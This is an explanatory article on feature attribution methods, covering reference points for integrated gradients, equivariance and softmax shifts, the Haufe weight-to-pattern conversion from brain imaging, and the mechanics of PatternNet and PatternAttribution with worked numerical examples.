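A reference point should represent missing information, but few inputs do. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input and has correctly learned that very low levels are dangerous. If the reference is zero, a common choice, a patient with a blood sugar of zero would get a score of zero for that feature because the input equals the reference, even though such a level would be fatal. Images have the same problem. When the user picks a single colour as the reference, pixels of that colour get no credit, as happened with the black ball that scored zero.

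Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative reference points on Inception V4, an image classifier. One is the image furthest from the input within the allowed range, but that image contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy of the input is closer to the ordinary idea of missing detail, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise will match some pixels by chance, so the user has to average over many draws. The same averaging works with real images, as in expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues that draws reference points from the training data and averages the resulting maps.

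The joint-shift identity shows how each of these behaves in the 2017 test. The table ignores effects at the image border and assumes that the user recomputes the reference point from the shifted data, with one allowed range for all pixels.

| Reference point | Same shift at every pixel | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | map changes | map changes |
| Lowest value in the dataset, at every pixel | same map | map changes |
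| Furthest allowed image from the input | same map | map changes |
| Blurred copy of the input | same map | map changes |
| Random values within the allowed range | same map | map changes |
| Input plus Gaussian noise, without clipping | same map | same map |
| Training images, averaged | same map | same map |

Training images shift by the same constant as the input because they go through the same preprocessing, so the user needs the data but does not need to know the shift m. This answers the checkerboard case, but Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples to converge.

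A comparison of reference points found no single best one. It removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the class score fell. Training images and uniform noise did well, but the blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The test depends on how it defines a missing pixel, and it may favor methods that use the same definition.

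*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that even in linear models, the best attribution method depends on how the test replaces pixels. If the test sets pixels to zero, gradient × input and integrated gradients are optimal. If it adds uniform noise to them, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are. The investment model C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ makes this plausible. Removing the 100,000 dollars in the first investment lowers C far more than removing the 1,000 in the second, but a random change of up to a dollar affects C about ten times as much in the second. Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, an image classifier, and found that the ranking depended heavily on the replacement value. None of the usual values both removed the information and kept the images similar to ordinary ones.

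The figures in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) give a rough idea of how much the reference point matters. On 500 ImageNet pictures, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero reference, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, on a faithfulness measure where higher is better. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from the reference point to the input, scored 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314 with the same three references. Its advantage over integrated gradients therefore shrinks from 0.189 with the zero reference to 0.010 with the blurred copy.

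Recent work increasingly chooses the reference point to suit the question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), applied to microscope slides of tissue, takes its reference from slides without a tumour, so the map shows what separates a tumour slide from a healthy one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers weather and climate models, where "no signal" has no obvious meaning. It suggests using the seasonal average for the day or another forecast as the reference, and warns that an average state may never occur. These choices make sense because a specialist can interpret the comparison.

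Other proposals are meant to spare the user from choosing a reference point. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over reference points along the line between an initial reference and the input, so it still needs the initial one. *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference by the model's predicted probabilities rather than pixel values. This definition at least does not depend on the encoding, because the two networks in the shift experiment assign the same probabilities.

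### From constant shifts to symmetries

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, gave a precise version of the requirement for symmetries, meaning reversible transformations that leave a model's prediction unchanged. As with the digit that moves within the frame, the map should move with the object, which mathematicians call equivariance:

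e(ρx) = ρe(x)

where e is the attribution method and ρ the transformation. To measure it, Crabbé and van der Schaar average the similarity between the two sides over all the symmetries, or over a random sample if there are too many. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. They applied the test to images, heart recordings, molecules, clouds of points in three dimensions and text.

The reference point matters here too. Gradient-based methods are provably equivariant if the symmetries only rearrange the features and leave the reference point unchanged. Shifting a uniformly black image leaves it unchanged, but shifting a random reference generally doesn't. Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that uses random references, produced different maps for an image of a T-shirt and a shifted copy, even though the model gave both exactly the same probability.

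This conflicts with the advice from the shift test. A uniform black reference is unchanged by translation but does not follow the checkerboard, and the reverse is true of individual training images. Averaging over enough images can satisfy both requirements if the collection as a whole looks the same after a translation.

Crabbé and van der Schaar cite the 2017 result as a starting point, but their framework does not cover it. The framework applies to finite sets of transformations that leave zero unchanged, and adding a constant moves zero. They also compare two inputs to one network, whereas Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks. When Crabbé and van der Schaar trained an image network on randomly moved copies of its data, its predictions became almost invariant, but its attribution maps were still far from equivariant.

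### Adding the same function to every class score

There is another shift that no choice of reference point can fix. A classifier usually computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Adding the same quantity to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the added quantity can be any function h(x) of the input. The gradient of each class score then changes by the gradient of h, which can be anything.

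Suppose class A scores 2x₁ − x₂ and class B always scores 0. The gradient for A is (2, −1). Subtracting 2x₁ from both scores gives −x₂ for A and −2x₁ for B. The difference between them is still 2x₁ − x₂, so every probability is unchanged. But the gradient for A is now (0, −1), which suggests that the first input has no effect on class A.

The plain gradient passed the input-shift test but fails this one. Integrated gradients also fails, because it adds the attributions of h to the map whatever the reference point, and for a suitable h these are not zero. The defender can still give a modified form of the reply, because the class scores really are different functions. The user's mistake was to explain a score that means nothing on its own. The gradient of the training loss, which depends on the probabilities, doesn't change. Neither does the gradient of the difference between two class scores,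 which is (2, −1) in both cases here.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a large image classifier. After the deliberate alteration, heat maps computed from the class scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed, while those computed from the probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could in principle differ in the same way.

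If class-score gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that training happens to make each class score behave like a measure of how typical the image is of that class. In their experiments, strengthening this tendency made the gradient maps more structured, and weakening it made them less structured. The maps may therefore contain information about what the classes look like, which is different from how the model tells them apart.

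### Baselines and stability in 2026

Sarpong and Commey treat sensitivity to the reference point as a sign that a method is not fully specified. In their taxonomy, an attribution depends on up to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference point, the path from that point to the input, the range of perturbations, and the rule for passing relevance through the network. They argue that a study should report these choices along with the attribution map, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

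This fits the input-shift result well, since the two conflicting maps then reflect two different comparisons. It fits the class-score result less well, because Sarpong and Commey take the function under study to be the class score before the softmax, so the choice of output is not among the five.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, built a benchmark on a principle close to input invariance. They rotate, move, brighten, compress or add noise to an image, and compare the attribution maps before and after only if the model's top class is unchanged, because otherwise a changed map may reflect a changed decision. Across about 70,000 images, Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a late layer, was more stable than integrated gradients. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.72 and integrated gradients 0.46, where 1 means identical maps.

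A model can keep its top class while becoming much less confident, so this condition is weaker than the one in 2017, when every output matched exactly. The benchmark also compares the two maps without moving or rotating the original to match the altered image. By Crabbé and van der Schaar's standard, a correct map should move with the object, so part of what the benchmark counts as instability under rotation is correct behaviour.

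The published retention rates (the share of images that keep their top class) are also hard to trust. The highest rates reported for any model and dataset are 88.1 per cent for rotation, 94.4 for noise, 11.7 for compression, 9.0 for brightness and 0.6 for translation. Even these average only about 41 per cent, yet the paper gives an average of 63.3 per cent for ImageNet.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that their reference point for integrated gradients is zero. But they also normalise the images with ImageNet's channel statistics, which subtracts the average colour. If the reference point is set to zero after that step, as is usual, it represents a uniform grey image. The strip that appears at the edge when they move an image is also filled with zeros, but before normalisation, so it is black.

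## Why does a model's weight vector not point at the signal?

Choosing a better reference point doesn't change the model's weights, which are the subject of the second critique from 2017. A model can give a large weight to an input that carries no information about the answer, because that input helps cancel noise in another input. Brain-imaging researchers had worked this out for linear models some years earlier.

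### A heartbeat in two channels

A brain scan records many channels. In electroencephalography (EEG), a channel is an electrode on the scalp, and in functional MRI it is a voxel, a small block of brain tissue. Researchers often train a linear classifier to find out what a person is seeing or doing. The classifier multiplies each channel's value by a weight and adds up the results. Many researchers have drawn these weights as a map of the brain and assumed that large weights marked the regions involved in the task.

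Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used two channels to explain why this can go wrong:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal, the activity that differs between the two experimental conditions, and d is a distractor such as the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, even though the second channel contains only the distractor.

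The same thing can happen with points in time. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a picture may subtract the activity before the picture from the activity after it. Someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that the brain responded before the picture appeared.

Whether (1, −1) is a good answer depends on who needs it. The designer of a brain–computer interface, which lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain activity, wants to recover s as accurately as possible and would do worse without the second electrode. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which channels contain s, so the right answer is (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on the classifier's weights could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one, since weights can be small where the signal is strong.

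### From filter to pattern

The weights (1, −1) are a filter, and (1, 0) is the corresponding pattern. They belong to two kinds of model. A backward model computes the quantity of interest from the data:

ŝ = w·x

A forward model describes how that quantity appears in the data:

x = ŝa + ε

where a is the pattern and ε is everything else in the recording. The brain process produces the measurements, so a classifier, which starts from the measurements, runs backward.

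We can get from one to the other by assuming that ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Take the covariance of both sides of the forward model with ŝ. The right-hand side becomes a · Var(ŝ), because ε drops out. The left-hand side is Cov(x, w·x), which equals Cov(x)w, where Cov(x) is the matrix of covariances between all pairs of channels. Therefore

a = Cov(x) w / Var(ŝ)

If the model extracts several quantities at once, the filters become the columns of a matrix W and the patterns the columns of a matrix A:

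A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹

Haufe and colleagues proved that no other forward model fits the given filters under this assumption. In the heartbeat example, if the heartbeat and the signal vary independently, the second channel has zero covariance with ŝ, and the conversion gives (1, 0).

The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of the paper's examples, the first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. The noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The first channel alone correlates at 0.83 with the condition, and the second at 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. That weight is positive this time, so its sign doesn't show that the channel is uninformative either. Converting the weights as before gives a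 pattern proportional to (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues then simulated 64 channels on a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. Across 100 datasets, the weights of three versions of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, correlated with the true pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. All three classifiers put large, statistically significant weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Two were regularised, meaning that training penalised large weights. This raised the correlation but did not remove the spurious weights there. The simulation was a hard case, though, with 60 per cent distractor to 10 per cent signal.

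Another test used five minutes of EEG from one person resting with closed eyes. The electrical field of a small source in the brain spreads smoothly over the scalp, so a map of where a signal appears should look like the field of such a source. For the five strongest rhythms, a single source reproduced the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

For ordinary least squares, the most common kind of regression, the conversion only gives the covariance of each channel with the target. The weights are w = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y), where y is the target, so multiplying by Cov(x) leaves Cov(x, y). Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that this covariance can be calculated without training a model, and in their simulation it recovered the signal as well as the patterns did. The conversion is more useful when the model is regularised, or when there is no known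 target to correlate the channels with.

### The toy case from 2017

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans and colleagues rewrote the two-channel example in terms of directions:

x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1)

The model has to recover y. The noise ε is now a single random number, unrelated to y, that moves both inputs together. The signal direction (1, 0) is the pattern and (1, 1) is the direction of the distractor. The weights have to pass the signal and block the distractor:

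w · (1, 0) = 1

w · (1, 1) = 0

The only solution is w = (1, −1).

Suppose that y = 1 and ε = 3. The input is then (4, 3), and the output is 4 − 3 = 1. Gradient × input gives (4, −3), so the second input looks like strong evidence against the prediction, although it holds only noise. These scores are the sum of (1, 0) from the signal and (3, −3) from the distractor. The distractor's two scores cancel when added, so the total equals the correct output and completeness holds. But a heat map displays each input's score separately, so the distractor still affects both displayed scores.

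With y = 1 and ε = −2, the input is (−1, −2) and the scores are (−1, 2). Both scores have changed sign, even though the signal is the same and the output is still 1.

No fixed reference point, whether black, grey or average, gives the correct attribution in both cases. Measuring from (3, 3) corrects the first map, because the attribution of the input (4, 3) becomes (1, 0). But (3, 3) is the distractor in that input, and in the second case the reference point would have to be (−2, −2).

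We can also vary the two directions and solve for the filter each time:

| Signal direction | Distractor direction | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Rotating the distractor rotates the filter, even though the signal stays in the first input. Changing the signal while the distractor stays at (1, 1) only changes the filter's length or flips its sign. The signals (2, 0) and (3, 1) have the same filter, although the first is in only one input and the second is in both, so nobody could tell from the weights alone which of the two the model was trained on.

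This separation depends on having only two inputs, where a single distractor restricts the filter to one line. With three inputs and a distractor along (1, 1, 0), the smallest filter that works is (1, −1, 0) for the signal (1, 0, 0) but (⅓, −⅓, ⅔) for the signal (1, 0, 1), so the signal also affects the direction. Kindermans and colleagues write that the direction is "largely determined by the distractor", and the extent depends on the number of distractors relative to the number of inputs.

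### When filter and pattern agree

If the distractor is orthogonal to the signal, the filter points along the signal. With the signal along (1, 0) and the distractor along (0, 1), the model only has to give the second input zero weight, so the filter is (1, 0), the same as the pattern.

It also disappears when the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and unrelated from one input to the next. No choice of weights can cancel such noise. The model can only reduce the noise in its output by keeping its weights small, and the smallest weight vector that still recovers the full signal points along the signal.

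Real data are likely to contain both kinds of noise. Suppose that the distractor along (1, 1) has variance τ² and that each input also has its own independent noise of variance σ². The least-squares filter for the toy case is then proportional to

(1, −τ² / (τ² + σ²))

The second weight is close to −1 if the shared noise dominates, −0.5 if the two variances are equal, and 0 if there is no distractor. The pattern is (1, 0) in all these cases. So how much the critique matters for a given model depends on how much of the noise its inputs share.

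The conversion formula implies that the filter and the pattern point the same way exactly when multiplying w by the covariance matrix only rescales w. This is always true for uncorrelated inputs with equal variances. If the inputs are uncorrelated but their variances differ, the filter and the pattern still have the same nonzero entries with the same signs, but the relative sizes of those entries can differ. Haufe and colleagues note that the channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. Pixels in photographs are also correlated, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

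### Carrying the argument into neural networks

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks in a short 2016 paper, *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, a year before the two critiques. They found it striking that explanations of neural networks relied mainly on the gradient, which brain-imaging researchers considered unsuitable for the purpose. A neuron is a linear model up to its ReLU, so the argument applies to each neuron separately, with the neuron's inputs as the channels and its output before the ReLU as the quantity to extract.

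They used this to reinterpret deep Taylor decomposition. A distractor produces an output of zero, just as a root point does, so choosing a root point amounts to guessing which part of the input is distractor. Whatever remains after subtracting it is the assumed signal. For the toy input (4, 3), ignoring biases, three choices give:

| Root point | Assumed distractor | Assumed signal | Attribution |
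|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (basic LRP rule) | (0, 0) | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |
| Nearest root | (3.5, 3.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Root from the pattern | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The basic LRP rule assumes that the data contain no noise, while choosing the nearest root assumes that the signal lies along the weights. All three attributions add up to 1, so they all satisfy completeness, and the neuron outputs zero for each of the assumed distractors. Choosing between the attributions therefore requires information from the data.

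Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed estimating each neuron's pattern by regressing its inputs on its output, much as in brain imaging, and using the result in the backward pass. PatternNet and PatternAttribution later developed this idea. Because such a pattern would be the same for every image, they restricted it to the inputs that were active for the given image.

Their experiment used a small network with 200 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise ran from 0 to 0.8, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Without noise, the basic LRP rule gave the crispest maps, but they deteriorated as the noise increased. The maps based on patterns changed much less.

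This experiment only weakly supports the distractor argument. Kindermans and colleagues point out that the crisp maps came partly from the black background, which scores zero only when there is no noise. If the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, as Gaussian noise usually is, it was also isotropic, and filter and pattern should agree in that case. A variant that assumed the signal lies along the weights also withstood the noise about as well as the one that used patterns. The experiment therefore counts against assuming that there is no noise, but it doesn't favour patterns over weights. The paper called for benchmarks in which the relevant part of the input is known.

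### How often does noise get a large weight?

Some brain-imaging researchers thought the warning about weights went too far. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples from Haufe and colleagues all had weak signals, and tested stronger ones. They combined an artificial signal with real background activity from electrocorticography, which records from electrodes inside the skull.

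The background was a five-minute recording from one epilepsy patient at rest, with 38 usable channels. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda cut it into short trials and randomly labelled each one as condition A or B. After quality checks, 60 A trials and 56 B trials remained. They then added an artificial response to the A trials, varying its strength from 1 to 8 times the noise level and the number of channels containing it from 2 to all 38, for a total of 285 combinations. For each combination, they trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a sparse method that tends to use few channels.

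The weights were fairly similar to the added signal, with an average similarity of 0.66 for the support vector machine and 0.58 for the sparse method, where 1 means the same direction. These averages rose to 0.84 and 0.72 with one value per channel instead of one per moment in time. Channels without signal ranked high only when the signal was weak, and they seldom made the top ten. Testing each channel separately also led to errors, because it produced false positives when the signal was strong.

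The two-channel example is therefore not typical of every dataset. But the result is less reassuring for recordings like those Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda usually see. They estimate that only 2 to 20 per cent of the channels in a real recording respond to a given condition. That is at most seven of 38, so any complete top ten must include at least three channels without signal. They also note that they did not vary the correlations between channels, which stayed as they were in the one recording. This matters because the shared noise in the two-channel example determines how much weight the uninformative channel receives. They conclude that weights can be trusted in some cases, but that it is hard to know whether a particular dataset is one of them.

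Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) are more cautious in their review, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. They repeat the point about noise, using the example of a voxel that contains only noise but gets a large negative weight. They add that a weight near zero does not show that a voxel lacks information, because when two voxels are about equally informative, the fitting procedure may select one and drop the other.

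### Do weights and patterns replicate?

Later studies of brain connectivity checked whether two separate groups of people produce the same map, which doesn't require knowing where the signal is. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two maps agree perfectly and around 0 when they have nothing in common.

The first results were poor for both weights and patterns. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, predicted healthy young adults' cognitive test scores from the strength of the connections between brain regions. They repeatedly drew 400 people, split them in half and trained a model on each half. Agreement between the two models' weights was below 0.3. Converting the weights to patterns and doubling the sample each helped only marginally, and agreement stayed below 0.4.

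A much larger sample changed the picture. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, used scans of 5,260 children, split into halves of about 2,630. For cognitive scores, the agreement between the halves was:

| Model | Raw weights | Converted patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Linear ridge regression | 0.08 | 0.68 |
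| LASSO | 0.02 | 0.60 |

With kernel ridge regression, patterns from a sample of 200 agreed better than weights from the full halves, probably because many different sets of weights give nearly the same predictions when inputs are strongly correlated. A small change in the data can then switch the model from one set of weights to another. A pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions, so it stays nearly the same.

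Patterns were less stable where the models predicted badly. Agreement under kernel ridge regression fell to 0.57 for measures of personality and 0.53 for measures of mental health, both of which were harder to predict than cognition. A 2016 tutorial, *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, had already advised caution with patterns from poorly performing classifiers. Brain-imaging researchers still use the conversion, which they now call the Haufe transformation, for instance in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

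Chen and colleagues split a map's expected error into variation between samples and a bias that is the same in every sample. Comparing two halves of a dataset detects only the variation, so a map that replicates can still be wrong. They illustrate the conversion of weights into a pattern with one connection that contains the cognitive score minus head motion and another that contains only head motion. The best weights are (1, 1), and the conversion correctly gives the second connection zero. But this works only if motion is unrelated to the score. If children who score lower also move more in the scanner, the motion connection will covary with the prediction and appear in the pattern of both halves.

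## How do PatternNet and PatternAttribution work?

PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the weight-to-pattern conversion to deep networks. They estimate a pattern for each neuron separately and use these patterns in the backward pass. PatternNet estimates the signal in the input, while PatternAttribution divides the output among the input features.

Kindermans and colleagues introduced both methods in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, which appeared online in May 2017 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. Both methods need training data as well as the trained network, because the patterns must be fitted to that data before the first map is computed.

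### Measuring what an estimate leaves behind

Ignoring the bias, a neuron with weights w computes y = w·x before its ReLU. A signal estimator S is any function that estimates the signal in the input x. The remainder, x − S(x), is the estimated distractor.

The estimated signal S(x) should at least reproduce the output, so that w·S(x) = y, but infinitely many estimators do this. In the toy example from the same paper, x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1) and w = (1, −1). Every estimator of the form S(x) = y · (1 + t, t) reproduces the output, because (1 + t) − t = 1 for any number t, but only t = 0 gives the true signal.

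To choose between them, Kindermans and colleagues examine the remainder. If the estimator has captured the whole signal, the remainder should be useless for predicting y. They find the linear read-out v that predicts y best from the remainder, and subtract its correlation with y from 1:

ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(y, v·(x − S(x)))

A score of 1 means no linear read-out can recover anything about y, and 0 means a linear read-out can recover y perfectly. Ordinary least-squares regression finds the best v.

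In the toy case, the remainder is (ε − ty) · (1, 1). If y and ε are independent and have the same variance, the magnitude of its correlation with y is |t| / √(1 + t²). ρ is 1 minus this magnitude, so it equals 1 at t = 0 and falls as t moves away from 0 in either direction, reaching 0.55 at t = −½ and 0.29 at t = 1.

The score also depends on how noisy the data are. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the signal, the wrong guess t = −½ scores 0.84, because the noise masks the part of the signal that the estimator missed. The score is therefore useful for comparing two estimators on the same neuron, but not for comparing one estimator across different neurons.

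### Three guesses on the toy example

The simplest assumption is that everything is signal, S(x) = x, as in the basic LRP rule.

Another is that the signal lies along the weights:

S(x) = w/(w·w) · y

Kindermans and colleagues argue that DeConvNet and Guided Backprop assume this implicitly, since both send a neuron's output back along its weights.

The linear pattern comes from optimising ρ. The score is perfect when the remainder has no covariance with y, which requires cov(x, y) = cov(S(x), y). If the estimator has the form S(x) = a · y, the right-hand side is a · var(y), and so

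a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

This is the formula that Haufe and colleagues had derived for brain imaging, reached by a different route.

For the toy input (−1, −2), where y = 1 and ε = −2, the three assumptions give the following results. ρ is again computed assuming equal variances.

| Assumption | Estimated signal | Remainder | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is signal | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | 1, trivially |
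| Signal lies along the weights | (0.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.55 |
| Linear pattern | (1, 0) | (−2, −2) | 1 |

The top row shows that ρ is informative only for estimators that have to leave out part of the input. An estimator that treats the whole input as signal leaves nothing from which to predict y, so it receives no penalty, even though its signal estimate here includes all of the noise. Strictly, the correlation is undefined in this case because the remainder never varies.

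### A separate pattern for active neurons

The linear pattern describes all inputs with one direction. A ReLU neuron gives training a reason to treat its inputs differently. The weights have to cancel the distractor only where y is positive, since errors elsewhere never reach the next layer. Kindermans and colleagues therefore use two patterns:

S(x) = a₊ · y if y > 0, and a₋ · y otherwise

The backward pass never uses a₋, because the ReLU blocks it. The estimator includes a₋ so that the remainder does not indicate whether the neuron fired.

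To derive a₊, write E₊ and E₋ for averages over the examples with positive and non-positive y, and π for the share of examples with positive y. The covariance then splits into two parts:

cov(x, y) = π(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) + (1 − π)(E₋[xy] − E₋[x]E[y])

The covariance of S(x) with y splits in the same way. Optimising ρ requires only that the two totals match, but Kindermans and colleagues match each part separately. For the positive part, substituting S(x) = a₊ · y gives

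E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y] = a₊ · (E₊[y²] − E₊[y]E[y])

Since w·x = y, the bracket on the right equals w multiplied by the whole left-hand side. Dividing by it gives

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]))

A small example shows what the extra pattern can add. With w = (1, −1) as before, suppose y is uniform between −1 and 1, and the input is (y, 0) when y is positive and (0, −y) when it is negative. Whenever the neuron is active, it is responding to the first input alone. The formula correctly gives a₊ = (1, 0), while the linear pattern is (0.5, −0.5), which mixes the two cases.

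The linear pattern still has a perfect ρ here, even though its remainder, (|y|/2, |y|/2), contains information about y. A linear read-out misses this information because |y| is the same for positive and negative values of y, which makes it uncorrelated with y. If the read-out had to predict the neuron's output after the ReLU instead, the correlation would be 0.45 and ρ would fall to 0.55.

### The two backward passes

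Both methods reuse ordinary backpropagation. Suppose neuron k received zₖ on the forward pass and the value Rₖ arrives from above on the way back. It sends input i:

- plain gradient: wᵢₖ · 1[zₖ > 0] · Rₖ
- PatternNet: aᵢₖ · 1[zₖ > 0] · Rₖ
- PatternAttribution: wᵢₖaᵢₖ · 1[zₖ > 0] · Rₖ

Each input sums what it receives from the neurons above it, and aᵢₖ is the entry for input i in the a₊ of neuron k. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, turns the PatternNet program into PatternAttribution by changing one function to return the weights multiplied by the patterns instead of the patterns alone. Either map takes one backward pass, whereas Alber's version of integrated gradients takes 32.

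A two-layer network with no ReLUs receives the toy inputs. One hidden neuron computes h₁ = x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal, and the other computes h₂ = x₂, which is the noise ε. The output is f = 2h₁ + h₂, so ε carries information about f even though it is noise for h₁. For the input (4, 3), h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and f = 5.

With equal variances again, the linear pattern is (1, 0) for h₁ and (1, 1) for h₂, since ε moves both inputs. The output neuron's pattern is (0.4, 0.2). PatternNet starts with 5 and sends 2 to h₁ and 1 to h₂. Multiplying each value by its neuron's pattern and adding the results gives 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (1, 1) = (3, 1). PatternAttribution instead multiplies by the elementwise product of weight and pattern, which is (0.8, 0.2) for the output neuron, so h₁ receives 4 and h₂ receives 1. Neuron h₁ then passes its 4 to the first input, and h₂ passes its 1 to the second.

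| Method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 8 | −3 |
| PatternNet | 3 | 1 |
| PatternAttribution | 4 | 1 |

PatternNet returns the best linear estimate of the input, given only that the output was 5 and that both inputs average zero. Alber therefore displays it as a colour picture in the input's own range, but uses heat maps for PatternAttribution.

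PatternAttribution's result is less natural for this particular input. Neuron h₁ contributed 2 to the output and h₂ contributed 3, but the method assigns them 4 and 1. The patterns are fixed after fitting, so the method makes the same 80–20 split for every input to this network. These percentages are the two neurons' shares of the variance of f across the data. In a network with ReLUs, the input affects the map only through which ReLUs are on, which values the max-pooling layers select, and the overall scale.

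The fixed split also weakens completeness. Each neuron's shares add up to what it received, because w·a = 1, and in the example the scores correctly add up to 5. But in a ReLU network, a hidden neuron that is switched off still receives its usual share, which its ReLU then blocks, so that part of the output is never attributed to the pixels. The basic LRP rule avoids this loss because it gives no share to a neuron with zero activation, which contributed nothing to the output.

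PatternNet can also count the same signal twice when neurons in a layer are correlated. If two hidden neurons detect exactly the same thing, each one's pattern describes the full signal, and PatternNet adds the two together. Haufe and colleagues' formula for several filters corrects for this by dividing by the covariance of the extracted quantities. PatternNet omits this correction because it estimates one neuron at a time, and Kindermans and colleagues describe the combined estimate as an approximation.

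Applying the methods to other architectures requires more decisions. Batch normalisation often follows a convolutional layer, and software can treat the pair as one linear step or as two. Alber notes that the effect of such choices on layer-by-layer methods is unclear. In 2019 Alber also listed attention layers, which language models depend on, as a remaining challenge for most of these methods.

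### Why this amounts to learning a root point

With a root point x̃, deep Taylor decomposition gives input i of a neuron the share

Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) / (w·x) · R

PatternAttribution starts at x and moves along the pattern until the output reaches zero, which gives

x̃ = x − a · (w·x)

The point x̃ is a root because w·a = 1, so w·x̃ = w·x − w·x = 0. Substituting it into the rule replaces xᵢ − x̃ᵢ with aᵢ(w·x). The factor w·x then cancels and the share becomes wᵢaᵢR, which is PatternAttribution's backward step.

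The basic LRP rule and the nearest root fit the same scheme, with a = x/(w·x) and a = w/(w·w) respectively. PatternAttribution instead estimates the direction a from training data, so fitting the patterns is the same as learning the direction in which to search for each neuron's root. The root point still varies between inputs because it is each input's estimated distractor.

Kindermans and colleagues leave the bias out of the estimate because a constant does not covary with the output. A neuron with bias b outputs b at x̃, so x̃ is not strictly a root.

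### The tests on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimators on a trained VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below. They fitted the patterns on half of ImageNet's training images, which took three to four hours on four GPUs. They used the other half to fit the read-outs v for ρ. This took longer, about 24 hours per estimator on one GPU, because every neuron needs its own read-out. All the reported scores come from the 50,000 validation images, which were not used in either step.

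The ρ comparison covered random directions, the weights, the linear pattern and the two-regime pattern. Random directions removed almost none of the information about the output. The weights removed noticeably more in the first layer, where filters and patterns seem to be similar, but not much more than random directions in the higher layers. Kindermans and colleagues concluded that the weights do not show what a neuron detects, and that the assumption behind DeConvNet and Guided Backprop is therefore wrong.

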